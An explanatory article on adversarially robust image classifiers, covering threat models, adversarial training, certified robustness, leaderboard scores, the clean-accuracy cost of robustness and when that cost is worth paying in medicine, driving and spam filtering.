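# Deploying adversarially robust classifiers in medicine, driving and security

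## What is an adversarially robust classifier?

An adversarially robust classifier is a machine-learning model trained or built to keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input to cause an error. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. For example, it might sort scans by the organ they show, camera images by the kind of traffic sign in them, or files into malicious and harmless. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which often have many millions of numerical parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. A standard model, trained this way without any defence, can be very accurate on new inputs of the same kind and still fail on nearly every input that an attacker has altered.

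In the usual illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted every value in a photograph of a panda by about one step on the scale digital images use to store brightness. For each value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, and shifted it in that direction. A person cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet classified the altered picture as a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) recounts.

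In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) slightly altered a CT slice of a right kidney, and a model without robust training classified it as the wrong organ. The altered slice is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the weakness with simple arithmetic. A unit in a neural network multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight by a small amount ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by the same amount, so that every change increases the sum. With n input values and weights of average size m, the sum increases by ε × m × n, which can be large even when ε is tiny, because images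 contain many values. Even the thumbnail photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Shifting each value by 3% of its range changes the sum as much as moving about 90 values with average-sized weights from one end of their range to the other.

### Threat models and perturbation budgets

A classifier's robustness is always relative to a particular kind of attacker. A threat model states the assumptions about what the attacker knows, is allowed to change, and wants. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a specific one, such as "benign" for a malignant lesion.

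Robustness tests usually limit the size of the change an attacker may make to an input. This limit is called the perturbation budget, or ε, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. One common measure, ℓ∞ ("L-infinity"), is the largest change to any single pixel value. Most digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 permits eight steps up or down, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128.

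The other common measure, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker can move one value halfway from black to white, or move all 3,072 values by slightly more than 2/255 each. The two kinds of budget overlap, but each allows changes that the other forbids. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the 0.5 budget, while moving one value across half the range is about sixteen times the change that 8/255 permits.

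Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute which way to push each pixel, as with the panda. In a query-based attack, the attacker can only use the running system, and so submits altered inputs and keeps the alterations that bring the output closer to an error. A transfer attack needs even less access, because the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and then uses them on the real one. This works because separately trained networks tend to fail on the same images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with two networks for handwritten digits, one of which they had trained to resist attack. Images made against the defended network fooled the undefended one 40.9% of the time, and the rate in the opposite direction was 19.6%.

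### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train on attacks. Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average error on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low average error on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the network with parameters θ, and δ the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Training alternates between an inner search for δ and an outer update of θ. One round with the settings from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) goes as follows.

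1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random perturbation to each.
2. Compute for every pixel value which direction raises the loss, and move the value 2/255 that way.
3. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8/255 from the original. Carry out steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
4. Adjust the parameters so as to lower the loss on the attacked images, then start again with the next batch, against the network as it now stands.

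Ten steps of 2/255 are enough to move a pixel value across its whole permitted range. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a digit classifier on images attacked with a single large step, which cut its error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the one-step method favors speed over strength. Many small steps find better attacks.

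Step 4 needs justification because the worst perturbation changes as soon as the parameters do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses Danskin's theorem to argue that the step should work. For smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, because they are not smooth everywhere and the inner search finds only an approximate worst case. In the paper's experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell consistently.

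Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step inner search makes each round of training take nine times as much compute as an ordinary round. Training with a faster search can fail partway through, when the network learns to withstand the one quick attack it trains on and loses its resistance to longer searches. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong fast configuration avoided this failure only half the time until the researchers added a safeguard.

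Many recent systems replace the plain loss in step 4 with a loss called TRADES, which balances ordinary performance against stability:

loss = CE(y, f(x)) + β × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

CE, the cross-entropy, is the usual training loss on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities shift when the attacker adds δ, and it is zero if they do not shift. Suppose a confident two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the unaltered image and 60% under attack. Its CE is 0.11 and its KL is 0.23. A less confident network that gives 70% in both cases has a CE of 0.36 and a KL of zero. At β = 1, the confident network has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.36. At β = 5, the value that both Bartoldson and colleagues and Mouton and colleagues chose, its total rises to 1.24, and training strongly favours the less confident network.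 A larger β therefore raises robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a specified attack and budget, but lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs classified correctly.

### Certified robustness

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Testers can show only that certain attacks failed, and a stronger attack may still succeed. Certified robustness means a proof that no change to the input within a set size limit alters the classifier's answer, though some of these proofs hold only with high probability. Some proof methods track every input within that limit through the layers of a network, but they are hard to apply to large models. Randomized smoothing avoids that difficulty because it uses only the network's answers.

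Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, set out the procedure. The operator adds random Gaussian noise of strength σ to the input, asks the classifier for an answer, repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most frequent answer. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives that answer. If p_A is above one half, the majority answer stays the same for every change to the input whose ℓ2 size is at most

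R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.99 into 2.33. Roughly speaking, a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only a little, and a large majority cannot disappear in so short a distance. With σ = 0.25, a majority of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a majority of 99% a radius of 0.58.

Repeated predictions are needed because p_A isn't known exactly. The operator estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound instead. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p_A exceeds about 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.375 at σ = 0.25. If 100,000 copies agree, the bound rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 0.95. Park and colleagues cite up to 100,000 predictions per image for the standard procedure, or about 110 seconds on one graphics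 card, which is too slow for a moving car. Their own method trains a second network to predict the size of the majority in one pass, then subtracts a safety margin for that network's errors. Its certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of that achieved by sampling.

Even a perfect certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a smoothed classifier can provably give the same wrong answer for every input within the certified radius. The guarantee doesn't cover changes whose ℓ2 norm exceeds that radius, which very likely include an attacker repainting a corner of the image.

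### Reading a robustness score

Most published robustness figures come from attacking the classifier, usually with AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. It combines four attacks: two versions of the step-by-step search described above, a targeted search for the nearest point at which the classifier's answer changes, and Square Attack, which only queries the classifier. The classifier succeeds on an image only if it gets the image right under all four. A few entries from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, all at a budget of 8/255, give an idea of the range.

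| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained leader (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Small network with a robustness proof | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 catalogue that compares robust models with standard ones, lists the MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy is 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. Out of 10,000 test images, the model misclassifies 640 without an attack. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that can change each pixel value by up to eight steps, causes errors on another 1,832, or nearly one in five of the images that the model had classified correctly. The model still classifies the remaining 7,528 correctly under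 these four attacks at this limit.

That count is slightly too high. MeanSparse is an operation that researchers add to a trained robust model to suppress small variations in its internal signals. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, makes the model misclassify another 218 of the 10,000 images and lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%. The underlying model scores 73.71%, so RobustBench ranks it first and the MeanSparse version second. RobustBench records the same reversal on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. MeanSparse appears to raise a model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but an adaptive attack lowers it to 42.25%.

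Bartoldson and colleagues published the leading model in 2024, and nothing newer seems to have displaced it. Bunzel notes that the most recent entry in RobustBench dates from that year, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the model first.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because new attacks can lower it but not raise it. A proof gives a lower bound. For the small network in the table, the developers can prove a robust accuracy of 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. The leading models have no comparable lower bound to set against the 73%, so their true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be lower by an unknown amount.

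An attacker with full knowledge of a model is not always the best at finding its weaknesses. Some defences leave the model fragile but make its gradients useless for finding attacks, which researchers call gradient masking. A cruder method can then do better. One RobustBench entry's accuracy under attack falls from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers add adversarial images made using the related model it derives from. Another's drops from 18.50% to 7.40% after thirty restarts of Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

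The natural target for robust accuracy is also below 100%, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. One altered horse, for example, did not look like a horse to the human viewers. The study was small, but it is consistent with the team's projection that present methods level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end processors.

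The 75.28% applies only to the kinds of attack included in the test. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 model, trained against small ℓ2 changes, on attacks that could alter only 20 of each image's 1,024 pixels, but by any amount. Under the stronger of these attacks, the model classified about a tenth of the test images correctly.

### Attack and accident

People often call a model "robust" when it copes with sensor noise, blur and compression. Adversarial robustness is a separate property, because an attacker chooses changes to do harm. Random changes mostly cancel out in the sum that a network unit computes, while an attacker's changes all push the sum in one direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on random noise of the same size as their attack. These classifiers still got 86% to 90% of attacked images wrong, hardly better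 than the 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

RobustBench has separate leaderboards for adversarial attacks and accidental corruptions, and one large network appears on both. Its developers trained it adversarially with perturbations of up to 8/255. It correctly classifies 92.23% of clean images, 82.82% of corrupted ones and 66.56% of attacked ones. A much smaller network trained with Gaussian noise correctly classifies more of the corrupted images, 85.04%, but the corruptions include Gaussian noise, which gives this network an advantage.

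Training a classifier to resist attacks can nevertheless help it handle accidental image defects. Mouton and colleagues tested standard and adversarially trained models on medical images with added noise, blur, changed contrast and similar defects. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the degraded images, averaged over the classes, from 27.72% to 60.90% for retinal scans and from 24.89% to 45.78% for tissue slides. It brought no such advantage for chest X-rays. The comparison may overstate the benefit of adversarial training, since the researchers trained no model on the defects, and they acknowledge that doing so could narrow the gap.

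## How much ordinary accuracy does robustness cost?

Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs than standard ones do. The accuracy gap is the robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs (its clean accuracy) minus that of a standard model for the same task, in percentage points. A robust model with 84% clean accuracy has a gap of −2 if the standard model reaches 86%, and −10 if it reaches 94%. Papers on robust training rarely give the standard model's accuracy. They usually report the robust model's accuracy with and without an attack, and compare both numbers with those of earlier robust models.

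Bunzel collected the missing figures for 186 robust models from four RobustBench leaderboards. Two use CIFAR-10, one uses CIFAR-100, and one uses ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard accuracies come from public leaderboards, model libraries and the papers that introduced each architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers). The table shows average gaps in percentage points.

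| Test and budget | Robust models | Best standard model | Gap to best | Gap on matched architecture | Exact matches only | Ten most robust models, gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 99.50% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 | −5.70 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 99.50% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 | −5.85 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 91.00% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 | −13.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 96.08% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 | −21.21 |

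None of the 186 robust models matches the ordinary accuracy of the best standard model on its dataset. The average gap ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 points, or from 3.5 to 17.5 points when Bunzel compares networks of the same or a similar architecture. The gap is largest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The ImageNet attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much as the CIFAR attacker, so the ImageNet figures would probably be worse under the CIFAR limit.

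The averages over all models include some old and unusual entries. The CIFAR-10 list goes back to 2018 and includes the small network with a robustness proof, which is 54.77 points less accurate than the best standard model. The ten most robust models give a better idea of how much accuracy is lost today. On CIFAR-10, their average gap is 5.85 points. They misclassify 6.35% of unaltered images on average, about thirteen times the best standard model's 0.5%.

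The accuracy lost to robustness has fallen over time. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%. The best standard model improved from 87.54% to 91.00% over the same years, so the gap between it and the average robust model shrank from 25 points to just under 14.

### Choosing a baseline

The accuracy gap between robust and standard models depends heavily on the standard model chosen. For example, the robust MeanSparse model misclassifies 640 of the 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. The standard model on the RobustBench leaderboard misclassifies 522, so MeanSparse is 1.2 percentage points less accurate. The best standard model misclassifies 50, which widens the gap to 5.9 points.

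Part of the best standard models' lead over robust models is unrelated to robustness, because some have newer architectures and some learned from huge additional collections of images. Comparing robust models with the median standard model avoids this problem, and Bunzel finds that it shrinks the average gap on ImageNet from 17.88 to 9.48 points. But this comparison can make robust models look too good, because the ImageNet leaderboard includes models that learned from only one or a few examples per class, with scores as low as 38.1%.

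Comparing robust and standard models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training, so it suits researchers who want to know how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. For the more practical question facing a hospital or carmaker, the natural baseline is the standard model it would otherwise deploy, tested on the organization's own data.

The matched figures are also approximate. For 94 of the 184 robust models with a match, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the same architecture and used a related one. For example, the smaller WideResNet-40-8 stands in for WideResNet-70-16, a very large network that many robustness researchers use. A standard version of the large network would probably score higher than the stand-in, so the comparison may understate the accuracy lost to robustness. One robust CIFAR-10 model even scores 0.17 points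 higher than its stand-in.

On CIFAR-100 the error seems to go the other way. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies the stand-in scores 95.34%, but this is its score on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. Where Bunzel found an exact match on CIFAR-100, the standard network typically scores about 78%. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is more reliable, although it comes from only ten models.

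### Why robustness costs accuracy

A standard model learns to use any pattern that helps it predict the label, including patterns that a small change to the input can reverse. Adversarial training penalises the model for relying on these fragile patterns, so the model loses whatever information those patterns carried.

In a made-up example, robustness lowers ordinary accuracy from 99.9% to 90%. Suppose one clear sign in a scan gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time. The scan also contains 10,000 faint signs, each of which is right only 51% of the time, because disease shifts its value by 3% of its normal variation. If the faint signs vary independently, adding them up gives the right diagnosis 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each value by 6% of its normal variation reverses every faint sign, and the sum is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that has to withstand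 this attacker must ignore the faint signs, so its accuracy is 90% even when nobody attacks.

Mouton and colleagues tested whether real medical images contain such patterns. They used five collections of small images from the public MedMNIST set: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, abdominal CT slices and breast ultrasound.

1. They trained a standard network on the ordinary images.
2. They took every training image that the network classified correctly, picked a class at random, and changed the image by up to 4/255 per pixel value until the network gave that class as its answer.
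3. They relabelled the image with the randomly chosen class. To a specialist, the resulting collection would look like the original images with the wrong labels.
4. They trained a new network on this mislabelled collection.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with the correct labels.

The visible anatomy in the new training set was unrelated to the labels, which matched only the fragile patterns that the attack had switched. A network that learned only these patterns should do well in step 5 only if they also occur in ordinary images and help to classify them. The new network reached a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

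Mouton and colleagues then used adversarial training to discourage reliance on fragile patterns. Balanced accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.55% to 76.08% for tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% for retinal scans. Across all five datasets, the loss ranged from about 2 to 12 points. Under AutoAttack, the robust models kept between 57% and 74% balanced accuracy, while the standard models fell to almost zero. On chest X-rays, the robust model scored 83.68% without an attack, only two points more than the network trained on fragile patterns alone.

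The standard models' advantage also depends on clean test images. The robust models were far ahead on degraded versions of the same tissue slides and retinal scans, as the earlier comparison of attacks and accidents showed. The patterns that help a standard model on images like its training data seem to be of little use once image quality changes. Whether a hospital would benefit from switching to a robust model depends on how often its images are degraded or attacked.

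These numbers don't transfer directly to clinical products. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, far too small for many of the details a radiologist looks for. The defects were artificial, and the study had no images from other hospitals or scanners. All the networks had the same architecture and were trained from scratch. Because adversarial training takes so much computation, the researchers tried fewer settings for some of the robust models, which may have made the gap slightly larger.

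### Is the loss inevitable?

The experiment explains why today's robust models lose accuracy, but not whether every robust model must. An influential early result suggested a real conflict. Tsipras and colleagues, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), constructed a two-class problem for which, in the summary by Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, no linear classifier can have both a low ordinary error and a low error under attack. A linear classifier compares a single weighted sum of the input values with a threshold. Nakkiran later proved a sharper version for a particular problem:

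(error rate under attack) + (ordinary error rate)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive number γ. If γ were one half, a linear classifier with an ordinary error rate of 1% would get at least 90% of attacked inputs wrong. Nakkiran blamed the simplicity of linear classifiers for the conflict and suggested that a more complex classifier could do well on both counts.

Morris and colleagues follow up that idea by allowing classifiers of any shape. They start from the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more likely of two classes and therefore makes the fewest possible errors on unaltered inputs. They compare it with the classifier that makes the fewest errors when an attacker may move each input by up to ε. Each classifier divides the space of possible inputs into two regions, and the researchers prove a limit on how far apart the two divisions can be:

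distance ≤ C√ε if the boundary of the Bayes classifier has corners

distance ≤ Cε if that boundary is smooth

Here C is a constant that depends on the data but not on ε. The distance is roughly how far the worst-placed point in one classifier's region is from the other's region. An earlier bound by two of the same researchers used the factor ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that factor is 0.999, so the bound hardly shrinks as the attack gets weaker. The new factor, √ε, is 0.18.

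The bound measures how far the decision boundary moves. The number of extra errors depends on how many inputs lie in the strip between the old boundary and the new one. That number can be small, because near the old boundary the two classes are almost equally likely and even the best classifier is often wrong. The bound doesn't give an error rate to compare with Bunzel's gaps.

The theorem also applies to an ideal situation far from real training. It covers two classes and assumes that the developer can find the best of all possible classifiers. When training data is limited, the number of examples needed grows roughly like (1/ε)^(cd), where c is at least 1.5. For CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits, while the dataset has 50,000 training images.

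The size of the constant C is also a problem. Morris and colleagues show that, for smooth boundaries, C typically grows in proportion to d, the number of input values. With 3,072 input values and ε = 8/255, d × ε is about 96, but no two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance. Unless C/d is around a hundredth or less, the bound places no limit on how far the boundary can move.

These results suggest that the loss of accuracy comes from current networks, training methods and amounts of data, and that better networks and methods or more data might reduce it. But they give no reason to expect a particular robust model to be as accurate as its standard counterpart.

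Some claims about robustness and accuracy only appear to contradict each other because researchers use "robustness" for different quantities, as Liu (2026) points out in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*. One quantity is how often a classifier's answer stays the same after a change to the input, and another is how often the answer is correct after the change. A classifier that calls every scan healthy is perfectly robust in the first sense, even though it is wrong about every scan that shows disease.

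For two balanced classes, if changes flip right and wrong answers equally often, Liu's formula connects the quantities:

accuracy after the change = A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S)

where A is the clean accuracy and S the share of answers that stay the same. A model with 95% clean accuracy and 80% stable answers is right 77% of the time after the change. If robust training lowers clean accuracy to 90% but raises stability to 95%, the result is 86%. A real attacker does more harm than the formula predicts, because the attacker aims at correct answers and leaves wrong ones alone.

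### Reducing the cost

One way to recover accuracy is to run a standard and a robust model together. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this, relying on the fact that robust models are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Standard models, by contrast, are often extremely confident in the wrong answers that an attack produces.

The method reduces the standard model's output to a single vote for its preferred class. It then adjusts the robust model's probabilities to exaggerate the difference between confident and hesitant answers, and combines the two:

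mixed score = (1 − α) × standard vote + α × adjusted robust probability

Suppose the robust model has a weight of α = 0.6, and the standard model, with a weight of 0.4, gives "cat" 100%. If the robust model gives "dog" 50% and "cat" 40%, "cat" wins by 0.64 to 0.30. If the robust model gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 5%, "dog" wins by 0.54 to 0.43. The standard model therefore corrects the robust model's low-confidence answers, which are often wrong, but doesn't change its high-confidence ones.

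Bai and colleagues combined a robust network with a second network. On CIFAR-100, the combination gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the robust network alone and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Errors on unaltered images fell by 32% on CIFAR-100, 29% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on ImageNet. Neither network needs retraining, and the developer can later change the balance between clean and robust accuracy by recalculating four numbers, whereas TRADES requires training another model for each new balance. The combination needs more computation for every image, about 25% more in the least demanding case.

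The standard model's vote has no useful gradient, which creates a risk of gradient masking. Bai and colleagues designed adaptive attacks to get around this and report the mixture's robust accuracy under those attacks. The mixture's clean accuracy is still below that of the best standard models, by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 (95.19%) and 9.5 points on ImageNet (81.48%). The ImageNet gap is the smallest in Bunzel's list for that dataset, although Bunzel credits it to another model.

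Another approach changes the training. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale internal signals according to their average and spread. Clean and attacked images produce different signals, so a shared layer has to compromise. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, gave each kind of image its own normalization layers and let both use the rest of the network.

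They tested this on chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and CT images of lung tumours. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased scan above a randomly chosen healthy one. With shared layers, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the two smaller collections, MRI and CT. The loss was smaller on the X-ray collection, which had 191,027 training images. With separate layers, the AUC did not differ significantly from the standard model's on any of the three.

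Han and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy, because their main X-ray test used only 202 scans and they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. Their model also uses one set of layers for clean images and another for attacked images. They measured ordinary accuracy with the first set, but the protection comes from the second. In a clinic, the software would have to choose a set for each scan without knowing whether an attacker had altered it, and the study doesn't show that either set gives both full accuracy and full protection.

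In a later test on tissue slides, reported in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), ordinary adversarial training lowered the AUC for classifying kidney cancer from 0.960 to 0.954. Separate normalization gave 0.946, which was not significantly different statistically from the standard model, and protected the network no better against attack than ordinary adversarial training did. In a second, harder task, ordinary adversarial training lowered the AUC from 0.782 to 0.754.

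These losses are small compared with the 12 points that Mouton and colleagues found on tissue slides, but the pathology study trained against a far weaker attack, with ε = 0.0015 instead of 4/255 (about 0.016). It also used a different measure and different tasks. Within their own experiment, Mouton and colleagues also found that robust models trained at 8/255 were slightly less accurate than those trained at 4/255. A developer can therefore make the loss in accuracy look small by choosing a small attack budget, so a reported loss means little unless the budget is reported too.

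### Uneven losses

An average drop in accuracy can hide large differences between classes. If a ten-class model loses 6 points overall, it may lose 6 points in every class, or 30 points in two classes and nothing in the other eight.

Han and colleagues found that the effect of robust training on accuracy differed between diseases, which an average over all diseases would hide. On their main X-ray test, the robust models with separate normalization did well on an enlarged heart and on fluid around the lungs, but were less accurate and less stable than the standard model on pneumonia. Only 2.4% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and the researchers suspect that the robust models had too few examples to learn from. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the robust model was slightly worse than the standard one at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

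Protection against attack also varies between classes. *GF-Score* (2026) cites work by Benz and colleagues in which a single model's robust accuracy differed by more than 30 points between classes. *FERD* (2025) describes models that resist attacks well in some classes but remain vulnerable in others. These comparisons concern attacked images, so they don't show how the loss of ordinary accuracy varies between classes.

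Most remedies put more emphasis on the weak classes during training. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reviews methods that give errors in these classes more weight or train different classes against attacks of different strength. One method focuses training on whichever class is currently the worst. Another shifts robustness between similar classes, so making one more robust may make the other less so.

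Robust training can also affect groups of people differently. According to *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), it may preserve existing differences between groups on unaltered data, and earlier studies found that it can worsen several measures of fairness. In the paper's own experiments with two types of model, adversarial training raised balanced accuracy under attack by 7.77 and 11.45 points over standard training. Limiting the difference in positive predictions between groups cut that difference by about half but reduced the accuracy gains by 4.59 and 3.11 points.

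## When is the loss of accuracy worth it?

A robust model is worse than a standard one on ordinary inputs and better on attacked ones, so the choice between them depends partly on how often attacks happen. Most papers report accuracy when nobody attacks and accuracy when someone attacks every input. Real systems usually fall somewhere in between. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, cover the cases in between with a weighted average:

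overall accuracy = (1 − ρ) × clean accuracy + ρ × robust accuracy

Here ρ is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. Let Δacc be the standard model's lead on unaltered inputs, and Δrob the robust model's lead on attacked ones. Switching to the robust model loses (1 − ρ) × Δacc and gains ρ × Δrob. The loss and the gain are equal when

ρ = Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

This is the break-even attack rate. Below it the standard model gets more answers right overall, and above it the robust model does.

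Samsinger and colleagues applied the formula to a large CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Adversarial training had lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the break-even rate was about 17%. They also compared four robust versions of another model, which differed in one training setting. The undefended model was best up to an attack rate of about 10%, one robust version was best from there to about 30%, and another was best above that. The other two were not the best choice at any attack rate.

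Newer models have a lower break-even rate. If the standard model fails under every attack, the rate for the MeanSparse model, with Bunzel's gap of 5.90 points and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, is 5.90 / (5.90 + 75.28), or about 7.3%. More than roughly 730 of every 10,000 inputs would have to be adversarial for the robust model to be more accurate overall.

This result depends on the baseline. The break-even rate is 1.5% when the baseline is the standard model on the RobustBench leaderboard, which is only 1.18 percentage points more accurate than MeanSparse.

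Whether the loss of accuracy is worth it also depends on the attack used to measure robustness. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports AutoAttack scores that imply adding its method to an existing robust model would be worthwhile at attack rates above about 5%. Under the later adaptive attack, the addition lowers both robust and clean accuracy, so it isn't worthwhile at any attack rate.

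### Errors of unequal cost

The calculation so far assumes that a mistake on an attacked input does as much harm as any other mistake. Samsinger and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and acknowledge that it is disputable. Attackers usually pick the inputs where an error is most useful to them, so these errors may well be more harmful than average.

Suppose an error under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error. The gain from the robust model is then k × ρ × Δrob, and the break-even rate becomes

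ρ = Δacc / (Δacc + k × Δrob)

With k = 100, the break-even rate for MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 falls from 7.3% to about 0.08%, or one input in 1,300. The table gives the same calculation for the most robust model in each of Bunzel's four lists, again assuming that the best standard model fails under every attack.

| Test and budget | Gap to best standard model (points) | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Break-even rate, k = 1 | Break-even rate, k = 100 |
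|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −3.99 | 87.28% | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −5.90 | 75.28% | 7.3% | 0.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −12.20 | 62.12% | 16.4% | 0.20% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −20.95 | 44.78% | 31.9% | 0.47% |

The value of k can also be below 1. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) tested spam filters under several scoring schemes. In one, a correct answer earned 1 point, letting spam through lost 1 point, and blocking a legitimate email lost 10. Missed spam was therefore 2 points worse than a correct answer, and a blocked legitimate email was 11 points worse. Spammers alter only spam, so if the filter's ordinary errors were all blocked legitimate emails, k would be 2/11, or about 0.18. With the CIFAR-10 accuracies, the break-even rate would then be 30%.

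So the answer can range from a fraction of a percent to nearly a third, depending on two numbers that operators seldom know. Samsinger and colleagues note that in practice neither side knows how many inputs the attacker can influence, but they think the share is often small, perhaps as low as 1%.

An operator with a rough estimate of ρ can solve the formula for k to find how much worse an error under attack must be than an ordinary error for the robust model to be worth using. For the CIFAR-10 model, k must exceed about 8 if attackers alter 1% of inputs, and about 780 if they alter one in 10,000. In the latter case, attackers alter 100 of every million inputs. The robust model prevents about 75 errors on those 100 and makes about 59,000 additional errors on the rest.

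An operator can also account for unequal costs without replacing the model. Most classifiers estimate a probability for each class, so the operator can choose the answer with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one. If a lesion has a 10% chance of being malignant, and missing a cancer costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, "malignant" has the lower expected cost. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) tests this approach under six kinds of attack. Choosing the most probable class led to an average cost between 8.43 and 13.97, depending on the attack, while choosing the lowest expected cost kept it between 2.94 and 4.16.

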